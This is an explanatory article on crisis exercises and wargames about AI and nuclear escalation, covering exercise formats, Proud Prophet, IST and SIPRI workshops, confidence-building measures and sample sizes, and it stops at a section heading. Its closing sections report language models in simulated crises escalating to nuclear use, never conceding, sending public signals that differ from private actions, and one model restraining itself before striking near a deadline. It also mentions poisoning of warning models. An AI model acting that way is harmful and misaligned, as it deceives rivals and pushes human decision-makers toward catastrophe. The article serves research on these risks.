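# Joint Tabletop Exercises and Wargames on AI and Nuclear Escalation

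## What these exercises are and what they test

In a crisis exercise, participants play leaders, commanders and advisers responding to an invented emergency, and the organizers record their decisions. Militaries and research institutes have used such exercises to study nuclear war since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have added artificial intelligence to the scenarios, usually as software that advises the players or as part of the weapons and sensors. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have both held exercises involving AI and nuclear weapons, and some experts propose that rival nuclear-armed states take part in such exercises together.

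Writers in this field use "wargame" for quite different activities, so readers can mistake a finding about software for a finding about people. The formats therefore need to be distinguished before their results are discussed.

### Four formats

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which a facilitator presents developments in a scenario and players in assigned roles decide how to respond. The format suits open questions, such as which options officials would consider and what they would want to know about an AI system before relying on it. It is less suited to representing an opponent who retaliates, because the script often sets the next development in advance.

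In a wargame, the players' decisions change the situation that they and their opponents face next. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, uses much the same criterion, that players make decisions and then respond to the consequences. A wargame can therefore explore interaction, such as what a rival does after a limited strike and how the first side responds. But each play follows only one path through a crisis, and other players might have taken a different one. Yuna Wong of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, said in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) that "wargames can't prove anything and they can't validate anything". They can expose a weakness in a plan, and Wong recommends using them for that purpose.

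An experimental wargame is a simplified wargame played many times with one factor varied, such as the presence of AI advice, so that researchers can measure its effect. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), simpler rules let designers run dozens or even hundreds more plays than a traditional game allows and trace a difference in behaviour to its cause, but they also make the crisis less complex than one a real leader would face. These games address narrow questions, such as whether players with an AI adviser escalate more than players without one, and can give numerical answers.

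In a model-only simulation, AI models make all the decisions, so it is not strictly a wargame. Tecott, a reviewer at the US Naval War College, quotes the definition in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which requires human players, a scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. Simulations with language models can show how a particular model behaves in a simulated crisis, which matters if a government might take advice from one. They offer at best indirect evidence of what a president would do.

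### Proud Prophet and the case for playing

No war between two nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear exchange, so there is no record from which to estimate how such a war would unfold. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues consider wargames especially useful for research on rare events like this. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, gave another reason to use them. In a 1987 essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he wrote that however rigorous the analysis, a person cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". A live opponent can think of some of those things.

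Schelling had by then directed the umpires in the best-known demonstration, Proud Prophet, a secret US game that began in June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Jones (2026) reconstructs it in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so that their presence would not distort the play. The US side used NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the actual nuclear war plan.

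The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, followed by an invasion and chemical strikes on NATO air bases. As the front began to collapse, Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, on the theory that a small, visibly restrained use would persuade Moscow to accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team fired back in kind. Both sides moved to larger weapons and deeper targets, explaining themselves over a simulated hotline that neither trusted. By the time Weinberger ordered a general nuclear response, the last stage of NATO doctrine, Western Europe and Poland were in ruins. The game's simulated death toll was half a billion.

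The game's effect on policy is harder to establish than the retellings suggest. Rautenbach writes that it contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The Pentagon has released a heavily redacted after-action report, which, as War Room points out, omits the findings and their real-world implications. The claims about policy rest mainly on the accounts of Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, and Phillip Karber, who built it. Bracken says Weinberger and Vessey discarded several concepts after the game, including early nuclear use and launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads arrive). Both men are credible and were close to the decision, but they also had some stake in the game's importance. Anyone who credits the game with the Reagan administration's later caution also has to separate its influence from that of two events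 in autumn 1983: a false alarm at a Soviet warning centre and Able Archer, a tense NATO nuclear exercise.

According to one unredacted sentence, signals that one side thinks are simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". The Soviet team consisted of American officials and analysts working from Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. The finding is odd because the misunderstanding was between two groups of Americans with different briefs. The game could not show whether real Soviet officers would have responded to the first shells in the same way.

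### Where AI enters nuclear decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions about nuclear weapons and transmit the resulting orders. It includes radars and satellites, the officers who read their data, and the radio links to submarines. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that rule-based software, which applies fixed instructions, already helped with launch logistics and missile guidance during the Cold War. The current debate is about systems that learn patterns from data and whose reasoning their operators cannot readily inspect.

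Discussion centres on three functions. In strategic warning, AI could combine the growing volume of sensor data, check possible missile launches before anyone alerts the leadership and spot launch preparations in satellite images. Adaptive targeting means revising strike plans during a crisis. If a mobile launcher leaves its base, for instance, AI could find it again and propose a new assignment of weapons. Decision support covers software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, predictions or recommended actions. Even a system that only arranges information can influence the person reading it by what it puts at the top of the screen or how it words a summary.

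Governments have mostly addressed the final decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have committed to keeping humans involved in that decision, and in November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control it. Russia had made no similar statement by early 2025, according to Saltini, who adds that outsiders have no simple way to verify such promises. A leader can also keep full formal control of the decision while software shapes most of what that leader knows.

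*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how AI outside nuclear systems can also affect the risk of nuclear escalation. Its central concept is entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, aircraft, missiles and command posts. US early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Suppose a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite to blind its rival's conventional forces. If the satellite also serves the rival's nuclear forces, the rival may respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. An exercise that included AI only in the launch decision would not test this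 risk.

### The pathways an exercise can test

An escalation pathway is a sequence of events and decisions by which a crisis or conventional war could lead to nuclear use. SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. It is inadvertent when a state does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, typically because it has misjudged the rival's threshold. AI could contribute to all three kinds, and the literature describes five main ways it could do so.

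The most familiar pathway is time pressure, in which AI speeds up one side's detection, planning and strikes, the other side must respond before it can check what is happening, and its leaders act on a first report that turns out to be wrong. The danger depends on nuclear posture and geography. Russia and the United States keep forces that they can launch within minutes on warning of an attack, whereas China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch. Missiles between India and Pakistan, however, have a short flight time. A designer can easily test this pathway by giving some players less time than others.

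An AI system can also contribute to escalation more subtly, through the advice it gives a leader. If it recommends a strike without reasons that anyone can examine, and the leader has only minutes and no better source, the recommendation could tip the decision towards acting. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. SIPRI observes that this bias can persist even when users fully understand the system's logic, because the data are too complex or time is too short. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recalls a conventional example in which US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Operators may also make the opposite error and distrust a system that is right. Of the five pathways, this one best suits an experimental wargame, because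 researchers can hold the crisis constant and change only the adviser.

Conventional weapons can also raise the risk of nuclear escalation by threatening a nuclear arsenal. AI-enabled sensors and precision missiles make mobile launchers and submarines easier to find and attack. A country that doubts enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate may fire early in a crisis to avoid losing them. This can happen even if the conventional weapons work less well than the country fears. SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term and sees more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. It also thinks that worry about advanced US conventional weapons is probably one driver of China's nuclear build-up. The choice of countries may therefore decide the result of an exercise, and a scenario between the United States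 and Russia is a poor guide to one in South Asia.

Bad data can lead a country to retaliate against an attack that never happened. A warning model may mistake noise for missiles, or an adversary may have tampered with its training data (known as "poisoning"), causing the warning centre to report an attack. Something close to the first case happened in September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and did not report an attack. Messmer adds that machine learning systems need many examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises may misread a nuclear one. Better models since 2025 may well make fewer errors of perception, but they still have few nuclear crises to learn from.

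The slowest pathway is competition between states. When one state adopts AI in its nuclear forces, or its rivals believe it has, the rivals fear falling behind and rush their own systems into service before testing them properly. In the next crisis, both sides rely on tools whose faults they have not discovered. Saltini describes this pressure as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like a threat to the other. Rivals might match the technology or develop ways to deceive it, which would add to the problem of tampered data. A game that covers three days of crisis will capture hardly any of this unless it includes earlier rounds in which players choose what to buy and how long to test it.

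All five chains end badly, so a scenario built only from them partly decides the outcome in advance. Messmer makes a reasonable case that AI in early warning could instead lower the risk. It could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate by recognising patterns faster and analysing more data than a human can. Had a second, independent system contradicted the satellites in 1983, Petrov would have had more than intuition to go on. The effect depends largely on whether leaders get the minutes AI saves or lose them to faster weapons and earlier deadlines, and on how many false alarms come with the earlier warning. A fair exercise has to allow for AI either raising or lowering the risk, for example by giving one group of players a reliable AI warning system and another group a faulty one.

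### Exercises as a confidence-building measure

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of conflict by making states' intentions and conduct easier to understand. The classic nuclear example is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave each leader a quick way to ask what the other was doing, but it did not limit any weapons. Proud Prophet is a reminder that having such a channel does not make the messages sent over it believable.

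People propose joint exercises as a confidence-building measure because each side could learn, before a real crisis, which uses of AI the other would interpret as preparations to attack. Officials who have played through a false alarm together might also be more willing to doubt the next one, and would know whom to call.

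## Setting up a crisis exercise: players, scenario and the role of AI

In February 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reported on BOUNDAR(ies), a tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command. Players acted as national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise's design and the players' views of it. The arms control bureau of the US State Department sponsored the study, which also included interviews, round tables and two workshops. IST tried a different format in Washington on 10 April 2025, and SIPRI held a scenario workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025. The organisers made different choices at almost every step, and those choices limited what they could learn from each event.

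### The question and the players

Wehsener and colleagues thought that earlier research had catalogued the weak points of nuclear command systems but had not examined when an enemy would attack them or how the victim would respond. They designed their study to explore why a government would add AI to its NC3, what openings for attack this creates, and what dangers arise at successive stages of a crisis. They considered only technology that existed or that states were likely to deploy soon, which kept the players focused on systems that someone might buy. However, the technology that was near-term in early 2023 is now old.

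For the 2025 workshop, IST asked how new AI in NC3 would "transform strategic stability and deterrence dynamics" over five years. Such a broad question is useful for collecting concerns from people who rarely meet, but no decision by a player could answer it. In Stockholm, SIPRI asked more narrowly whether military uses of AI create new escalation risks or worsen existing ones, though its question also covers AI outside the nuclear forces.

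The organiser then has to find players. Officials know how advice reaches a leader, and they can take what they learn back to their offices. Engineers know what to ask about a system. IST included both in its BOUNDAR(ies) project, where senior members of the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office took part alongside AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong. Wehsener and colleagues believe that decision-makers with little technical background would have produced very different results on their own. They are probably right, since officials alone might have accepted a system that no engineer could build. But the mix of players is also a reason for care with the findings, because people who look for AI failures for a living will make the other players more suspicious of AI, and few leaders will have such an expert beside them in a real crisis.

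IST did not publish the number of players. It used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Neither Russia nor China took part. Wehsener and colleagues would ideally have included Chinese and Russian perspectives, but write that both governments had largely avoided talks on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear deterrence. Experts from both countries did attend a two-day meeting described in the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*. More than 25 specialists from eleven countries, including India and Pakistan, used scenarios there and then discussed CBMs. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a SIPRI report of June 2020, drew on this meeting and several others.

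More than 60 people attended the 2025 workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included the Pentagon and Air Force officials in charge of NC3 and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Having both buyers and builders present makes it harder to spend the day discussing products that don't exist, though some of the builders also have products to sell. Summarizing IST's wider work, its chief executive, Philip Reiner, said that NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrusted the data. He still expected AI to "seep into" warning, intelligence, communications and planning over time.

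SIPRI's Stockholm workshop brought together diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI did not name the seven states when it announced the event. Experts do not necessarily represent their governments, so the figure does not mean that seven governments agreed to take part.

### Real or fictional countries

Using fictional countries makes it easier for officials to speak, because officials don't have to hint at real war plans and no one can mistake their remarks for government policy. Players are also less likely to base their moves on what they already think of Moscow or Beijing.

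The drawback of using fictional countries is that the organiser has to supply everything players would already know about real ones. The players in BOUNDAR(ies) gave geography, alliances and domestic politics as much weight as the technology, so a nearer neighbour or a less reliable ally might have changed their advice. If the briefing is thin, players will fill the gaps from whichever real country the fictional one seems to resemble, and they may not all pick the same country.

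In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed real states in four imagined futures. The futures are built around two things that nobody can predict: how far states will integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and how strong the international rules on it will be. The scenario text, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, gives each future a short history and a hidden weakness.

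| World | AI in nuclear command | Rules | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but barred from changing or recommending nuclear target lists | A declaration led by the US and China, which all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea sign | Human control may not survive a crisis that leaves only minutes to decide |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread, with software that updates target lists in real time | None | Errors and deception may spread before people can intervene |
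| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only, such as logistics and maintenance | Shared restraint, with reporting | Each state defines a "critical function" differently, and some quietly hedge |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the US and China; aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Norms that the second group ignores | Cautious states must accept the risk or join the race |

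Naming real countries in the scenario lets a specialist on Pakistan use what she knows, but it also assigns blame before the discussion starts. Asymmetric Instability contrasts "responsible powers" with reckless outliers, and a Russian or Pakistani participant would have good reason to spend the day contesting that description.

IST also asked participants not to "fight the scenario", meaning that they should accept its premises and move on to the discussion. Organisers often need a rule like this because an expert can otherwise spend much of the session arguing that the opening events would never happen. But objections can also be informative. When AI researchers in BOUNDAR(ies) questioned whether the systems presented to them were realistic, their doubts led to one of the exercise's more useful findings.

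### How the AI appears in the game

The organisers of BOUNDAR(ies) described AI systems to the players and asked what they would do with them. A description takes little work to prepare and can cover a system that does not exist yet. But it cannot give players the experience of working with a machine that has been right every day for a year, after which many people stop checking its output. An exercise that relies on descriptions will therefore probably find more distrust of AI, and less automation bias, than the same officials would show after long use.

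Players also need to know how often a system is wrong. Participants in BOUNDAR(ies) worried about the lack of comprehensive accuracy statistics. Distrust is sensible without such figures, so the organiser can learn little from it about attitudes to AI.

The organiser should tell players how often the warning system misses real attacks and how often it raises false alarms, and give them enough political background to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose the system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 100 days without an attack. If the players put the chance of an attack today at one in 1,000, an alarm raises it only to about 9 per cent, because false alarms far outnumber true ones. Players told only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may take the same alarm as near-certain proof of an attack.

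Players should also know what the AI's output is for. One technical expert in BOUNDAR(ies) pointed out that the same algorithm carries different risks in different jobs. If officers use it to generate hypotheses, someone still has to check its warning of an attack, but if they use it to verify a hypothesis, they treat its prediction as the check. Technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend. If a scenario mentions only "an AI decision-support system", each player has to imagine one use or the other, and players can then disagree without noticing that they have different uses in mind.

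An organiser can also let players choose how autonomous their systems are. RAND, a US research organisation, did so in a wargame on conventional conflict that Yuna Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players set different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. If the organisers had fixed the level of autonomy in the briefing, they would not have seen players use it as a signal.

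### The sequence of moves

BOUNDAR(ies) had four main rounds and two intermediate ones, and the organisers added more AI as the game went on:

- **Round 1, integration:** the first AI systems enter the nuclear forces.
- **Round 1.5, adversary matching:** a rival copies those systems and tries to outdo them.
- **Round 2, data fusion:** the separate systems feed a single stream of data.
- **Round 3, decision support:** that stream feeds an algorithm that helps to advise the leader.
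- **Round 3.5, attacks on decision support:** an adversary goes after the algorithm or its data.
- **Round 4, targeting:** the decision-support system takes on the choice of targets.

The level of conflict also differed between scenarios, so players had to consider whether to develop and deploy AI as well as how to act once it was in place. By the attack in round 3.5, they knew what the AI's advice depended on and could see that one corrupted source might affect all of it. If the game had started with the attack, they would have been given a system they might never have agreed to buy.

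The organisers fixed the order of the rounds and the level of AI integration in advance, so a player who argued against AI in the first round would presumably still have received fused data in the second. The targeting tools also came last, just after an attack on the system that would house them, and some of the players' wariness about the tools may have been a reaction to that attack. Running the game again with the targeting round earlier would help to test this.

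Groups in IST's 2025 workshop first described their future world in one sentence and listed the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. They then discussed its effects on decision support, targeting and strategic warning, and finished with the questions that still needed research. Working backwards from a future is a good way to find the points at which governments could still avoid it. But the method gives no evidence about what leaders do under pressure, because participants don't make moves against an opponent who could surprise them, and they don't run out of time.

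SIPRI built its Stockholm workshop around three scenarios but did not describe them in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether players' decisions affected what came next. Other meetings on the subject were even less like games. SIPRI's account of a June 2025 workshop on AI and nuclear weapons and SIPRI (2026), which covers a November dialogue about escalation across military domains, describe participants discussing themes and mention no scenario. Such meetings can produce good ideas about risk, but they should not be counted as exercises.

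### What the organiser records

A useful record includes each player's final decision, what they knew at the time, what other information they asked for, how confident they were and why they chose as they did. Two advisers may both recommend waiting, one because the AI reported no attack and the other because she ignored the AI's report. If the organiser records only "wait", the exercise can't be used to study trust in AI.

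Wehsener and colleagues published themes from the discussion, without votes or scores. They refer readers to an appendix for the full design documents, but it contains only a set of scales for CBMs, so another team could not replay the game. For the 2025 workshop, IST released a document containing the four worlds and all 18 discussion questions, which others could reuse with its permission, but it did not include results. SIPRI said that its workshop would feed into a publication.

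Confidentiality explains some of these gaps, and officials would say less without it. But an organiser can withhold names and still record whether a speaker was an official or an engineer, a distinction that mattered a good deal in BOUNDAR(ies).

### What the BOUNDAR(ies) players did

The players trusted advice from humans more than advice from machines. Some explained that decision-makers learn how much to doubt a human intelligence report but have no similar sense of how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Several others warned that people tend to overestimate human intelligence too. Wehsener and colleagues consider the players' discounting of machine advice perhaps the most pronounced result, and suggest studying the size of the gap further.

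The result seems to conflict with the usual fear of automation bias, which the same players raised in discussion, but both could be true. Advisers who sit with AI researchers and have time to talk may discount a machine's advice that a tired duty officer would follow. The exercise provides evidence only about advisers in that setting, not about duty officers.

Officials and engineers also distrusted the systems for different reasons. The engineers questioned whether such systems could exist. The policymakers could not judge that, and distrusted the systems mainly because they found them hard to understand. The two groups also used the word "explainability" differently. AI researchers use it for technical methods that show how a model reached its output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could come and explain the output to them. In a crisis, an official who hears that a system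 is "explainable" might therefore wait for an explanation that no one present can give.

Despite their doubts, the players were willing to keep the systems switched on during the crisis so that they could compare the outputs with events and learn how reliable the systems were. Some were happy to test a system in this way but not to use it. That distinction is harder to maintain in an operations room than in an exercise, because a warning can influence advisers who have seen it even if they don't intend to use it. A later game could check this by showing the "test" output to one group and hiding it from another.

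Players found CasX, a targeting algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY, a targeting tool that analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Some thought that it might suit a tactical, non-nuclear setting better, or that it would be useful if it offered options for lowering the risk. This difference may be because specialists can check an estimate of casualties against population and weapons data, whereas an estimate of escalation depends on what a rival leader will do. But CasX may deserve more suspicion than it got, because a tool that makes a nuclear strike seem less deadly could also make a leader more willing to order one.

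The players worried about the other side's AI as much as their own. They feared that a rival would skip testing in the rush to deploy. They also feared that an attacker could corrupt their data without their knowledge, which might lead them to reject a system's correct outputs and accept its wrong ones. Some proposed going back to the last set of data they trusted, though they were unsure whether that was technically possible. Others wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, which would be unlikely to reduce tensions. Another proposal was to tell the adversary that the AI was still at the research stage, though the adversary would have no obvious way to check this.

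### The confidence-building measures

Wehsener and colleagues sorted the participants' proposed measures into four groups and placed the options in each on a scale from low to high effort and cooperation.

The first group contains promises not to use AI, or to limit its use, in certain weapons and military systems, including NC3. They range from a public statement by an official, which is the easiest to make, to an agreement signed by the nuclear-armed states, which is the hardest.

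Another group of measures covers standards for safety and responsible use. States could agree on how to test AI in nuclear systems, require a human to brief leaders on some AI outputs, or adopt a norm against poisoning data that safety depends on. Participants noted that better testing by a rival makes an accident less likely, but that sharing testing methods too freely may help the rival build better weapons.

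Measures for communication and crisis response range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message about an incident to a hotline linking the US, Russian and Chinese leaders. They also include emergency teams for AI incidents and a centre to identify who was behind a cyberattack on an AI system.

The remaining group, on education and shared knowledge, includes AI training for policymakers, contact between researchers in rival countries, and exchanges in which states explain their doctrine and what they mean by terms such as "strategic stability". The confusion over "explainability" is a fair argument for this group, since it arose among people who were mostly on the same side.

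The exercise supports the four groups of measures unevenly. It gave participants a reason to propose them, but Wehsener and colleagues do not report a round in which players used one. It is therefore unknown whether a hotline would have calmed the crisis after the attack in round 3.5. An organiser could learn more by running that round with several groups of players, giving only some of them a hotline to the other side, and comparing what they advise.

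## Measuring whether AI makes escalation more likely

A comparison of that kind needs many plays, because a single play gives almost no information about how often something happens. Suppose players in a scenario would use nuclear weapons one time in five. An organiser who runs the game once will probably see no nuclear use and may conclude that the scenario is safe. If nuclear use does occur, the organiser will have found a pathway and the decisions that led to it, but won't know whether it is common or a fluke. BOUNDAR(ies), for example, produced several plausible pathways but did not show how often they would occur.

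Rautenbach wants experimental wargames to fill this gap. He wrote for the European Leadership Network in August 2025 that the AI systems in question are secret or do not exist yet, so most of what experts believe about them rests on theory and historical analogy. He worries more about software that advises leaders than about machines that launch weapons by themselves. He argues that leaders' existing biases tend to favour aggression, and that short deadlines or a loss of skill could magnify them. His example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated target lists in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that human checks on its output took as little as 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified.

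A survey can't reproduce that situation well, because respondents never face the consequences of their answers. Wargame players do face consequences within the game, and Rautenbach cites research suggesting that this makes them behave more like real decision-makers. Nobody can check whether this holds for decisions about nuclear use. However, comparing teams with and without AI requires less realism than forecasting what leaders would do. If the artificial setting makes all players bolder, the difference between the teams may still be informative. The comparison would be misleading if the setting changed how players treated the AI, for instance if they guessed that the experiment was about the AI adviser and made a show of ignoring it.

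### How many games it takes

As an illustration, suppose that teams without AI advice use nuclear weapons in 20 per cent of games and teams with it do so in 40 per cent. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (the test's "power") and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. A standard approximation gives the number of games needed in each group:

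n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The researcher therefore needs about 80 games with AI advice and 80 without, or about 640 people at four players a game. The sample is counted in games rather than players because four people who agree on one decision supply one result.

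Smaller effects take far more games to detect. For a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the same formula gives about 290 games in each group, or some 2,300 people. Few organisers could find that many officials. They can use students, or measure something more common than nuclear use, such as putting nuclear forces on alert, but then they have to argue that students resemble officials or that alerts predict nuclear use.

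### Controlled games with human players

The largest human experiment discussed here concerned cyberattacks on nuclear command, not AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players, in which small teams acted as a national security cabinet. Handouts told each team whether its own NC3 was vulnerable and whether it could exploit a weakness in its rival's. *Wargaming War Games*, an earlier account of the design, describes random assignment to three such conditions and a control. The game had two separate moves and no umpire to work out their consequences, according to the archive entry for Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*.

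In the first scenario, 38 of 115 teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used them. In the second, 79 of 97 teams went on alert and nine used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. They saw more danger in teams' overconfidence in their own cyber exploits, which encouraged attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. A secondary danger was that vulnerable teams would delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. This suggests that AI might enter nuclear command during a crisis as a remedy for cyber vulnerabilities.

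Even this study was small for measuring nuclear use. By the formula above, detecting a doubling in nuclear use from 9 to 18 per cent would take about 220 teams in each condition, and Schneider and colleagues had 97 in total for the second scenario. The choice of players may matter too. In the first scenario, 11 of the 23 teams with an average age of 50 or more raised the alert level, compared with 2 of the 13 teams in their twenties. These groups are small and the gap mostly disappeared in the second scenario, but the gap is still a reason for caution about using students in place of officials.

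In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an experiment on AI called *Algorithmic Stability* with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups that differed only in the intelligence they received about Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had adopted AI, and the other knew only that Purple had some. Purple followed a script, moving from a political crisis to limited missile strikes and then to conventional attacks across the region, including on Green's early-warning radars.

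The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, in how forceful their first responses were, or in which part of Purple's military network they chose to attack. They also did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was in either of the later rounds. The exception was the conventional response in the last round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI used more force, arguing that a decisive blow would prevent something worse.

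The experiment's design can't support CSIS's argument that the lack of other differences is evidence against AI being inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of the AI itself. With about 15 people in each group, a test would reliably detect a rise from 20 per cent only if it reached roughly 65 per cent. The one positive result could also be a false positive, since six independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one. Still, it is plausible that ignorance of a rival's AI leads to harsher conventional strikes, and the idea is well worth a larger test.

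*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a third experiment, compared the decisions of more than a hundred national security experts with those of language models, in separate runs of the same crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The players had a new AI-enabled weapon, and had to recommend what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. The models are now old, and the game offered no nuclear options.

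More recent games have had people play against or alongside AI for other purposes. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played against an AI representing Russia in a fictional Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the game as a test of whether an off-the-shelf system could make a credible opponent. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, covers games in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants. A researcher could adapt such a platform by switching the assistant off for half the teams. Comparing teams with and without an assistant in a nuclear crisis would answer Rautenbach's question most directly, but none of the experiments above did this.

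### Crises played by models alone

Researchers can easily run hundreds of plays by replacing the human players with language models. In early 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations, in a study that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised for policymakers. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in rare cases up to nuclear use. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) drew attention to how much a model's answers to the same crisis could vary. Both results are out of date as descriptions of AI, but they shaped later methods.

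The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numerical scores Payne assigned to them.

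| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages show how often each model reached a given level or went beyond it. The figures are higher when counted by game, because a game counts if either side reaches the level. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 per cent of games for tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent for strategic threats. The last column includes outcomes the models did not choose, because Payne's rules included random accidents that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. Such accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear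 of a first strike.

No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more when the scenario had a deadline. In the open-ended scenarios, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the end, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

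Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. His deadlines were also known points at which a model would lose the war, while most discussions of AI and nuclear weapons involve a different kind of time pressure, such as having six minutes to decide whether a radar warning is real.

The makers of all three models have since released newer ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) tests more recent frontier models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It repeats each question, shuffles the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, which makes it a better check on reliability than Payne's 21 games. But the models answer separate questions instead of playing through a long crisis in which reputations build up, so the benchmark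 can't show whether newer models would repeat the pattern Payne found.

### Whether the escalation comes from the model or the game

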